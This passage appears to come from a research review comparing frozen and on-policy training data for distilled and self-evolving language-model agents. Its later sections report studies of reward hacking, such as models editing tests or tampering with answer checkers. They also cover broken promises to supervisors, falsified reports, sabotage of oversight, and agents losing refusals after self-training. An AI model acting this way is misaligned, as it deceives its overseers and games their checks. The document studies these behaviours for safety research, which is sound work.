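Training on only the start of each response takes less compute. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 256-token prefixes improved from 20.1% to 50.0% on MATH500 in 2.4 GPU-hours. However, its score on the science test GPQA fell from 11.2% to 1.0%.

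For agents, the teacher's compute includes reading the whole history of tool calls before it can help. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counts all of the teacher's work, including responses that a filter later rejects, separately from the tokens kept for training. In its method, the student starts a task, the teacher takes over at a random point for a few turns, and the student is trained on those turns with SFT. Having the teacher continue for several turns lowers the average compute per turn, because it can reuse its stored computation from reading the history.

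On a set of command-line tasks, this recipe did better than the best SFT run on full demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost. On ALFWorld, a text-based game, on-policy distillation scored below the short continuations, even though it used 9.9 GPU-hours and they used 0.67 GPU-hours. The student's part of the data came from a single checkpoint, and the dataset stayed fixed after that. A student can therefore benefit from training on its own states without the developer regenerating them throughout training.

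### Matching on outcome

Another approach is to set a target result and compare how much compute each design used to reach it. Thinking Machines did this with a target of 70%. This avoids choosing a compute budget that favors one design, but the ranking can depend on the target. If a design never reaches the target, there is no compute figure to report, and extrapolation gives only a guess.

Comparing runs by how quickly they reach a target score can also hide later declines. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a student reached 38.7% after 80 updates and then fell to 26.0% by update 200. The run looks efficient if the target is 38%, but looks like a failure at a fixed budget of 200 updates. Stopping at the first score above the target also favours noisy runs, which are more likely to cross it by luck.

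For side effects such as forgetting, it can be more useful to match the designs on KL divergence from the starting model, as Tang and colleagues did for preference tuning. This shows how much each design gains for a given amount of change. But if refreshed data works by moving the model further, matching on KL removes the effect under study. The two directions of KL can also rank the same pair of models differently, so experimenters need to choose the direction in advance.

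### A four-arm comparison

A sound test of fresh data would keep the starting model, prompts and loss the same and vary only the training text. The distillation setup of Piskorz and colleagues allows this. Forward KL is the safer loss because it is less sensitive to where the text comes from. Each arm would train on the same number of unique responses for the same number of updates.

| Arm | Who writes the responses | When |
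|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher data | the teacher | before training |
| Frozen self-generated data | the starting model | before training |
| Refreshed data | the current model | throughout training |
| Yoked control | another learner in the refreshed arm | throughout that learner's training |

The yoked learner has to start from different weights than the model whose rollouts it trains on, so the experiment needs a crossed design. It uses two starting checkpoints, A and B, with similar scores but different training histories. One copy of each checkpoint trains on its own fresh rollouts, which are recorded. A new copy of A then trains on B's recorded rollouts, and a new copy of B trains on A's. Comparing the two trained copies of each checkpoint keeps the starting weights equal.

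Each contrast would isolate something different:

- Frozen teacher data against frozen self-generated data shows whether it helps to train on states that the starting student reaches itself.
- Frozen self-generated data against refreshed data shows whether it helps for those states to change along with the student. Both arms have the same amount of new text, so volume can't explain a difference.
- Refreshed data against the yoked control shows whether the student needs to influence its own data. If the two do equally well, a developer could record one run and reuse it for many models. If the yoked learner does worse, the data probably has to respond to each learner's particular mistakes.

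Each arm needs its own search over learning rates, with the same number of candidates and a validation set separate from the final test set. When Liu and colleagues prepared a 4-billion-parameter student by SFT, it scored 29.0% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 53.4% at $10^{-4}$ and 0.8% at $10^{-3}$. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of the data.

The search takes less compute with frozen data because all the runs can share one dataset. In the invented example, trying five learning rates takes $13.6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs with frozen teacher data and $18.0\times10^{18}$ with on-policy distillation. If a comparison matched total compute, including the search, the frozen arm would get a sixth try. It is therefore best to give each arm the same number of tries and report the search compute separately, alongside the updates, generated tokens, FLOPs and GPU-hours of the final runs.

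Each random seed should also produce a new frozen dataset. Otherwise all the frozen runs share the same lucky or unlucky sample, and their results look more consistent than they are. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two arms with three seeds each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Ten seeds per arm would reduce it to 0.9, which is still too large to detect a 1-point difference reliably.

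## Studies of agents trained over many rounds

Most experiments so far trained a model once and then tested it. Agents that keep learning from their own work go through the iterative loop many times. In many of these systems, the agent also helps produce its own feedback, and sometimes the tasks and tools change during training.

Studies of agents trained over many rounds usually test the model on the same held-out tasks after every round. Some also track the length of its trajectories, the quality of its training data or the kinds of mistakes it makes. Researchers can track safety-related behaviour in the same way.

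### Gains that reverse

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned competitive programming through REINFORCE. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates, then fell to nearly zero by update 200. Comparing only the scores before and after training would show an improvement or a decline, depending on when training stopped. The detailed curve comes from a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared with other random seeds and with a 3-billion-parameter model.

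Measuring the quality of the training data can help explain a fall in an agent's benchmark score. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images wrote its own training questions over eight rounds. It accepted an answer when the model that proposed the question and the model that solved it agreed. The agent's score on V\*, a visual search benchmark, peaked at 78.5% in round 6 and dropped to 72.3% in round 7. A separate model judged 68.5% of the training questions to be correct in round 1, 58.7% in round 5 and 43.6% in round 8, so the data began to deteriorate before the benchmark score fell. Two models that drift in the same direction can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement becomes a less reliable check over time.

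### Ten rounds of retrospective distillation

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, trained agents for ten rounds with a method called retrospective self-distillation (RSD). Each round works as follows:

1. The current model attempts 200 tasks, once each, and its trajectories join a bank of all the earlier ones.
2. For every turn in the new trajectories, the system writes a note containing information the agent lacked when it acted. The note includes two similar tasks that went well, lessons from past successes and failures, a reflection on the agent's main mistake, and a record of what happened next.
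3. The same model reads the note and acts as the teacher, giving its probabilities for each token of the agent's actions.
4. The model trains to match those probabilities without seeing the note, using forward KL.

The note is "privileged" because only the teacher sees it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three seeds. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, ScienceWorld has simulated science experiments, and SearchQA has questions that require searching Wikipedia. STaR is an iterative version of rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

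| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | RFT | STaR | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8B | 62.9 | 66.9 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| ALFWorld | 14B | 69.3 | 71.0 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 8B | 15.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 23.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 14B | 12.9 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| SearchQA | 8B | 35.4 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| SearchQA | 14B | 35.4 | 36.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 |

STaR clearly beat RFT in only one of the six rows, so regenerating successful trajectories does not by itself explain RSD's gains. The detailed feedback on every action probably matters more.

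On SearchQA, RSD gained only about 3 points, although the notes contained useful information. Giving the notes to the untrained 14-billion-parameter model at test time raised its score to 41.4%, more than training achieved. On ALFWorld, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.4% with the notes, while the trained one reached 76.6% without them. One possible reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that hindsight about a search question is mostly facts that don't help with the next question, whereas household tasks share routines.

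In the runs that Zhou and colleagues plot, scores on ScienceWorld stayed near the starting level at first and improved noticeably only in later rounds. A study that stopped after a round or two might have found no benefit.

RSD's loss contains no reward, but information about success still reaches the model. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the environment's completion signal determines which past trajectories can serve as examples. The teacher also follows the student only until the benchmark score first drops, then stays at the best checkpoint.

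That rule came from a test of two simpler schedules on ALFWorld. When the teacher remained the initial model, the agent peaked at 68.2% and finished at 67.9%. When the teacher followed the student throughout, the agent reached 80.3% in round 7, then fell to 76.2%, 39.4% and finally 0%. The changing teacher is therefore 12 points better if training stops at round 7 but 68 points worse if it stops at round 10. Each schedule had only one run, but a collapse to zero is too large to be evaluation noise. Both agents trained on fresh rollouts, so the failure came from letting the teacher change too. If the student learns a bad behavior, a teacher built from that student is likely to share it and fail to correct it.

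### When imitation has too few successes

*CoTrace* (2026) reports experiments with agents that work on the command line. Training alternates between updating the model's weights and updating its *harness*, the software that formats its prompts, runs its tool calls and handles errors. The system adopts a new harness or new weights only if the agent newly solves more of 102 test tasks than it newly fails, with some allowance for ties.

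The supervised version fine-tunes the model on successful trajectories generated under the current harness. With a 4-billion-parameter model, only 2, 3 and 2 trajectories passed the filter in three successive rounds. The new weights solved 60, 60 and 63 tasks, while the versions they would have replaced solved 65, 65 and 69, so the system rejected all three updates. Reinforcement learning increased the number of tasks solved by a model of the same size from 67 to 79 over three stages, entirely through changes to the weights.

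*CoTrace* attributes the difference to the kind of signal each method needs. Imitation needs clean successes, while reinforcement learning can also learn from failures by comparing several attempts at the same task. For example, if the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure.

But those attempts would also give supervised fine-tuning an occasional success to copy, so the number of attempts matters. The reinforcement learning recipe used 2,304 rollouts per stage. At this model size, it took 100 GPU-hours per round, compared with 43 for the supervised recipe. The same agent could solve about 65 of the 102 test tasks, so the filter was probably another reason successes were scarce. Reinforcement learning worked where this supervised recipe didn't, but a supervised recipe that collected more successes might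 have done better.

Imitation did work with a 9-billion-parameter model. The system accepted two of five supervised updates, for a total gain of six tasks, and three of four reinforcement learning updates, for a gain of seven. The supervised updates used 30 to 50 trajectories per round. Another recipe pooled 149 to 308 trajectories per round from all the harnesses under test, including rejected harnesses, and the system accepted none of its three updates. The two recipes differed in several other ways, such as how many trajectories they allowed per task, but the comparison raises a problem specific to agents. A trajectory that the current weights produced under a different harness may contain prompts and tool outputs that the agent will no longer encounter.

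Accepting only updates that improve the score also hides declines. The 9-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run reached 90 solved tasks, and the next update lowered the count to 85. The system rejected that update, so a graph of the adopted versions would not show the drop.

Scores on the training tasks can fall even as the agent improves, because the system replaces tasks the agent has mastered with new ones. In one run, the agent solved 34, then 26, then 17 of 50 training tasks, while its test score rose from 75 to 81 to 83 out of 102.

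### On-policy distillation that got worse

*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counter-example to the idea that an agent should learn from its own trajectories. *Experience internalization* means training a model to act as if its prompt contained advice from past attempts, so that it no longer needs the advice. Like RSD, the method uses a teacher that is given more information than the student.

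The agents answered questions by searching and reading web pages. In each of three rounds, the current model attempted questions from a set of 15,000, and DeepSeek-V4, a larger model, summarised the attempts as general advice. At each step, the teacher received the pieces of advice most relevant to that step. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of passing on its behaviour:

- **On-policy:** the student writes the trajectory without the advice, the teacher scores it, and the student minimises reverse KL.
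- **Off-policy:** the teacher writes the whole trajectory with the advice, a filter keeps the successful ones, and the student minimises forward KL.

The table gives accuracy after rounds 1, 2 and 3 on two sets of web-research questions.

| Student | Who wrote the trajectories | WebWalkerQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | student | 35.0 / 32.4 / 31.5 | 28.8 / 27.2 / 25.6 |
| 4B | teacher, filtered | 30.6 / 30.7 / 33.1 | 29.8 / 30.1 / 33.3 |
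| 8B | student | 33.9 / 31.5 / 32.2 | 28.5 / 27.8 / 23.9 |
| 8B | teacher, filtered | 32.9 / 31.8 / 34.6 | 30.1 / 28.8 / 29.8 |

On-policy training was ahead on WebWalkerQA with both models after one round, but behind on both WebWalkerQA and GAIA with both models after three. Its scores fell by a modest 1.7 to 4.6 points, and every score remained well above the untrained models' 16.6% and 21.8% on WebWalkerQA and 13.6% and 18.5% on GAIA. GAIA has only 103 questions here, so no single decline is strong evidence, but on-policy scores fell with both models on both benchmarks. Scores on a third benchmark, BrowseComp-ZH, were all below 7% and too erratic to add much evidence.

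Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to limits on what the teacher can demonstrate. When the student writes the trajectory, the teacher can only correct individual steps in situations the student has already created. Suppose the agent is researching a company and opens a page about a different company with the same name. Ten steps later, the teacher may suggest a better search, but the trajectory still doesn't show an agent checking the name, finding the right page and answering. A successful trajectory written by the teacher shows all of these steps in order.

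This is the recoverability problem from DAgger theory. Corrections help most when the expert can recover from the state the learner has reached. Here the teacher is a weak expert, since it is supposed to be the same model with some advice. Trajectory lengths suggest that students got into situations they couldn't easily leave. The base model took an average of 2.5 turns per question and the teacher 4.5, but after one on-policy weight update the student took 21.9.

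The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the trajectories, because the two arms also used opposite directions of KL and only the off-policy arm removed failures. It's also unclear which model was the teacher. The main text describes it as the student model with advice, but an appendix lists generating the teacher's trajectories as one of DeepSeek-V4's tasks. If DeepSeek-V4 wrote them, the off-policy arm also learned from a much stronger model.

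Filtered teacher trajectories did not always prevent a collapse either. In another version, the teacher received the same full set of advice at every step. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on filtered teacher trajectories then scored 25.9%, 31.0% and 12.8% on WebWalkerQA, ending below its untrained score. On-policy training in this version ended at 19.9%.

The round-2 score of 31.0% showed no sign of the coming fall. But Chen and colleagues also tested each model with the advice in its prompt, and that score had already dropped from 28.1% after round 1 to 14.1% after round 2. If the teacher for round 3 was that same model with advice, it had become a poor teacher before the student's own score fell.

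The kind of failure also depended on how the teacher received its advice. When the teacher received the full set of advice at every step, round-3 models answered 64% of questions without using any tool, but they never did this when the advice was chosen for each step. Accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish an agent that searches for too long from one that doesn't search at all.

These results support having a better-informed version of the agent write complete examples, and regenerating those examples as the agent changes. The advice and the teacher's trajectories were new in every round, so both arms used refreshed data and the results don't support training on a frozen dataset.

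It remains unclear why RSD could improve for many rounds on the agent's own trajectories. RSD's teacher had access to each trajectory's outcome, which may have made its corrections more useful. The teacher also stopped changing once performance dropped. In addition, RSD used a learning rate less than a third as high and mostly shorter tasks. Any of these could explain the difference.

### Feedback that goes stale

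Even when rollouts are fresh, the feedback on them may suit an earlier version of the agent. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No More Stale Feedback* with ECHO, a method that trains an agent together with a *critic*, a second model that comments on the agent's attempts. The agent tries a task, the critic writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. GRPO then trains the agent on the scores of its new attempts and the critic on how much its critiques raised those scores.

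If $s_o$ is the original score and $s_r$ the score after the critique, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

$$\log\frac{1.1-s_o}{1.1-s_r}.$$

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives the critic a reward of 0.29, compared with only 0.05 for raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. The reward therefore still encourages the critic to find small flaws when the agent is already doing well.

Li and colleagues then froze the critic while the agent kept learning. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and DeepSearch is a set of questions that require repeated searches.

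| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO, critic keeps learning | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered all four scores, and on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld the agent did worse than with no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model, freezing the critic also lowered every score, by 1.3 to 13.4 points.

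The agent's mistakes also changed during training. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure at early, middle and late checkpoints, and the most common causes shifted in all four environments. On WebShop, general advice also fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while critiques of precise errors rose from 13% to 42%.

These findings fit the idea that old feedback loses its value, but they don't prove it. The frozen critic apparently stayed at its starting weights, so it had none of the training that made the other critic helpful. The shift towards precise critiques could reflect a better critic as much as a change in the agent's mistakes. A stronger test would train the critic with an early version of the agent, freeze it, and see whether its critiques become less useful as the agent improves. There is a hint of this in the WebShop training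 curves, where the agent with the frozen critic did well early but then improved more slowly.

Zhou and colleagues ran a related test by freezing RSD's notes. After three rounds on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the agent solved 67.9% with fully refreshed notes, 59.7% with the context from round 1, and 69.0% when only the lessons changed between rounds. The test set has about 134 tasks, so the 8-point difference between the first two results is about 11 tasks. This suggests that refreshing the feedback helps, and the test avoids comparing a trained critic with an untrained one.

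*SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference. The agent writes short pieces of advice, called skills, about its own completed trajectories and then learns to act as if it had them. Replacing these skills with a fixed library lowered its ALFWorld score from 91.8% to 84.4%. However, the fixed-library scores are identical in every category to those reported for an earlier method, SDAR, so the comparison may include other differences between the two methods.

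Another way to keep feedback reliable is to limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from the data the feedback is based on. *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* trains a new critic each round on a mixture of expert demonstrations and the agent's own trajectories, then keeps the agent's behaviour close to that mixture. The method falls between training on a frozen dataset and fully on-policy training, and it reportedly outperformed strong baselines on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

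### Data, updates and the choice of checkpoint

After ten rounds, an RSD agent has trained on 2,000 trajectories, ten times as many as after the first, so some of the gain may come from additional data and updates rather than from using a newer model to generate the data. The study had no arm that used the RSD loss to train on 2,000 trajectories from the initial model. The odds model predicts that repeated selection would add something beyond the effect of more data and updates, but testing that requires such an arm.

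Two arms can also train for the same number of rounds on different amounts of data. Chen and colleagues gave both arms the same questions, but a 21.9-turn trajectory has almost five times as many turns as a 4.5-turn one. The on-policy student may have trained on far more text per round, much of it from unproductive searches.

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint can make an agent seem to have improved when it hasn't. *CoTrace* estimates that repeated evaluations of the same agent vary by about two tasks out of 102. If ten equally good checkpoints had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of two tasks, the best score would be about three tasks above their true average. Actual changes between rounds can be larger. In one of Zhou and colleagues' ScienceWorld runs, where another model adjusted the notes, success fell from 28.5% after round 9 to 22.5% after round 10.

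The same problem affects agents that improve their stored memory instead of their weights. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) notes that a repair may pass its test only because of noise in the evaluation, and the question it seemed to fix then fails again in a later round. More rounds may not help. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026), a system answering search questions improved for a few rounds and then stayed level until round 40. A stopping rule ended the process after round 4 and selected the version from round 1, which did about as well on unseen questions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes comparing each round with the previous one and stopping when nothing learnable remains.

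Tests not used for training or selection better measure lasting improvement. *CoTrace* used its 102 tasks both to choose updates and to report its main results, but it also tested the final 9-billion-parameter agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems. With each model in its own adopted harness, the base model solved 37.3%, the supervised model 35.0% and the reinforcement learning model 41.0%. The supervised agent had gained ten tasks on the original test, four of them from its harness, but it did slightly worse than the base agent on SWE-bench Lite.

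## Studies of safety-relevant behaviour under each design

An agent can score better on held-out tasks while picking up habits its developers don't want. To study such a habit with a fixed dataset, researchers train a model on examples of it and test the result. This shows what the model learns from those examples. But because the researchers chose the behaviour and set its share of the data, the experiment can't show whether the model would have found the behaviour by itself, whether training would then have strengthened it, or what would have followed.

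*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might edit the program's tests so that they always pass. Researchers have studied reward hacking under both designs, so it is useful for comparing them.

### Learning from written hacks

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on written conversations in which an assistant exploits a task's grading. The models then hacked tasks they hadn't seen in training. Some, but not all, also showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The experiment doesn't estimate how often a model would start hacking without such examples.

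A model may also learn how to hack without becoming much more inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt told them to look. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen was also slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI suspects a connection. If so, a quick test on fixed data might help predict the outcome of a longer run, but two models are too few to tell.

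Training on frozen data can also introduce a behaviour that later training strengthens. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes an environment where a model can either solve a maths task or tamper with the code that checks its answer. Models learned to hack when as little as 1% of their SFT data contained hacking. The behaviour then resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original task. The odds model predicts this growth from a small start. A developer who tested the model after SFT but not after reinforcement learning could easily underestimate the problem.

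### Written hacks and discovered hacks

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the same evaluations to compare a model trained on written hacks with one that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

| | Written hacks | Hacks learned in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | a model in the o3-mini family |
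| Training | SFT on 6,000 synthetic answers that change, skip or hard-code tests | programming tasks with a grader that misses edited tests |
| Comparison | GPT-4o trained on answers without hacks | the same model, tasks and number of steps with a stricter grader |
| Hacking rate during training | fixed by the dataset | rose to about 80%, compared with nearly 0% under the stricter grader |
| General misalignment | 0% | 0% |
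| Confident answers without the tools they need | increased | increased |
| Removing safety oversight | increased | increased |
| Inventing facts about recent events | increased | no clear increase |

The general test consists of 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or unethical answers. Every model scored 0% on it, so in these experiments hacking led to more deception and sabotage without broad misalignment.

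The side effects were similar in both columns, which is some evidence that written hacks can substitute for discovered ones. But only the reinforcement learning runs show how the side effects developed. Deceptive answers and sabotage of oversight became more common during training under the weak grader, and less common under the strict one. The two runs differed only in the grader, so reinforcement learning by itself can't explain the increase. The comparison between the columns is weaker because the models differ, and it can't show which kind of training has the larger effect.

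Wang and colleagues also trained models to give bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. With SFT on written bad advice, prior safety training made little difference. With reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded bad advice, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it. They suggest that the initial model's behaviour may matter more for on-policy methods. The odds model gives a reason to expect this, since repeated selection multiplies whatever the model already does.

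The evidence for that suggestion is indirect, because the SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini. The starting model also mattered in some of the SFT experiments. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it on written hacks, or on harmless data from people, raised that rate up to threefold, mostly in the few areas where it had already misbehaved.

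Researchers can also use a frozen dataset to test how easily further training reverses a change. After SFT on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. That is encouraging for a developer who has noticed a problem and stopped its cause. But a reinforcement learning run with a weak grader continues to reward hacking, so the behaviour may not fade in the same way.

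### Hacks planted before reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. These models then showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests. However, the researchers had helped the models start hacking by telling them about the hacks, either in the prompt or in documents used for earlier training.

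At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with open models. They used Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Their coding environment allowed three hacks, and they introduced the hacks in two ways:

- In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them.
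- In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and posts describing the hacks. The prompts during reinforcement learning didn't mention them.

With prompts, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did, even though the documents had taught the models about the hacks. Knowing about a hack was therefore not enough for a model to start using it.

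The resulting misalignment was inconsistent. Averaged over six tests, misalignment rates were 4.0 to 6.4% in the four most misaligned prompted runs and 5.7 to 12.8% in the four document runs that learned to hack. One test, "frame colleague", accounted for most of the increase. In the most misaligned document run, the model failed that test 65% of the time and averaged a 2.4% failure rate on the other five.

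Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. In the document version, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned when it could hack than when it couldn't. The result was less clear for the smaller Olmo model, which also drifted slightly towards misalignment without access to hacks. This control matters because the documents alone had already raised misalignment in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such effect.

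Seeding makes sense when a model would otherwise take a very long time to find a hack. It lets researchers study whether reward strengthens a hack the model knows about, and what else changes as a result. But researchers can't tell from a seeded run whether the model would have found the hack unaided. The o3-mini run is better evidence on that question, since its hacking emerged during reinforcement learning without any reported seeding.

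These experiments also provide little evidence about whether learned behaviours persist. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. In one prompted run, the larger Olmo model learned to hack and later stopped, so a behaviour strengthened by training won't necessarily last.

*SimHack* (2026) learns the dynamics of hacking from reference runs and predicts when it will begin under other recipes, which could help developers anticipate it before a full run. The predictions captured shifts in onset when the model size, number of rollouts, learning rate or order of prompts changed. They also ranked the recipes by risk. The paper presents the method as a quick way to compare recipes, since it doesn't reproduce every detail of a run. The method still needs fresh rollouts for the reference runs.

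### Successive checkpoints of one run

Hacking is visible only when a task offers a way to cheat. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied the broader tendency to seek reward by testing how far a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs so that what the grader rewards conflicted with what the developers want.

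The method, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, works as follows:

1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Train one copy on synthetic documents stating that the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

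Let $R_1$ be the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers the behaviour, and $R_2$ the rate in the other copy. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further, even if the belief has a strong effect.

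The team applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They first used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones in all three pairings that included the grader. The three pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so a growing sensitivity to whatever the documents described doesn't fully explain the rise.

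The next test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

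The gap between the rates is more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

Every checkpoint received the same kind of synthetic training from a frozen dataset. This makes the checkpoints easier to compare, because a change in the response has to come from the checkpoint. The change could still reflect a better ability to absorb the documents, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate.

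The study gives good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, but only weak evidence about which feature of the training was responsible. It had no arm trained on frozen rollouts and, unlike the o3-mini experiment, no second run with a different grader. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations.

Other evidence links reward-seeking to hacking. The nonprofit Redwood Research trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the test files. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. These comparisons cover only the start and end of training, so they can't show when the tendency appeared.

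The model's explicit reasoning about its grader also became more common over the o3 run, according to earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite.

### Safety before and after self-training

In the o3 run, a company designed the tasks and the grader, but some self-evolving agents generate their own tasks, which gives developers less control over the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for self-evolution that leads to unintended harm.

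The researchers tested models from three self-training systems. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. AgentGen generates environments and then planning tasks to train an agent. SEAgent operates a computer and chooses new tasks based on its recent failures. None of the three is designed to train on harmful examples.

Every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model became less safe after self-training. SEAgent also became less safe in most of the categories tested. It carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before self-training, and clicked on phishing sites that it had avoided.

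Shao and colleagues then ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell gradually over the run, which suggests that the decline was cumulative.

The experiments compared each model only with its own earlier state, so they don't isolate the effect of fresh data. Ordinary fine-tuning could explain part of the decline in safety. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusals. AgentGen seems closer to training on one batch of generated data than to a repeated loop, and its model also became less safe. A control experiment could train the initial model for the same 200 steps on coding problems and solutions it had generated before training. If the model's safety fell just as far, feedback between rounds wouldn't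 be needed to explain the result.

Shao and colleagues found a large decline in refusals even when the weights stayed the same. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies in memory. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

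### Frozen and growing memories

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, came closer to a frozen-data control. Their agents also stored lessons from past tasks without changing their weights. One version used a memory that was built from a fixed set of experiences and didn't change during testing, while the other kept adding to its memory. In the main comparisons, all the stored experience came from harmless tasks.

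The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out, averaged over the five models that went through every condition. BrowserART tests web agents, and SafeAgentBench tests agents in a simulated household.

| Condition | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| No stored experience | 41.2 | 23.3 |
| Frozen memory | 52.8 | 30.8 |
| Growing memory | 53.4 | 29.9 |
| No stored experience, but longer instructions | 42.6 | 22.7 |

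The last row rules out the length of the prompt as the explanation. The agents became less safe because of what the experiences contained.

Frozen and growing memories had almost the same effect, so the decline doesn't require a feedback loop. However, the comparison is confounded because the two versions used different sampling temperatures and different software for storing and retrieving experience. An effect that depends on feedback might also take longer to appear. In the growing version, harmful behaviour increased quickly and then mostly levelled off, but Zhao and colleagues saw further decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

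Zhao and colleagues examined cases where harmless experience had turned an agent's safe response into an unsafe one. With GPT-4o on BrowserART, half the cases came from general routines for completing tasks. Another 45% came from actions that are harmless in most situations but dangerous in some, such as lighting a fire. In the remaining 5%, the stored experience had helped the agent format its actions correctly. Better formatting accounted for 39% of cases with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the household tasks. In these cases, the agent had previously failed to do harm because it made formatting mistakes, so some of the apparent decline in safety was an increase in competence.

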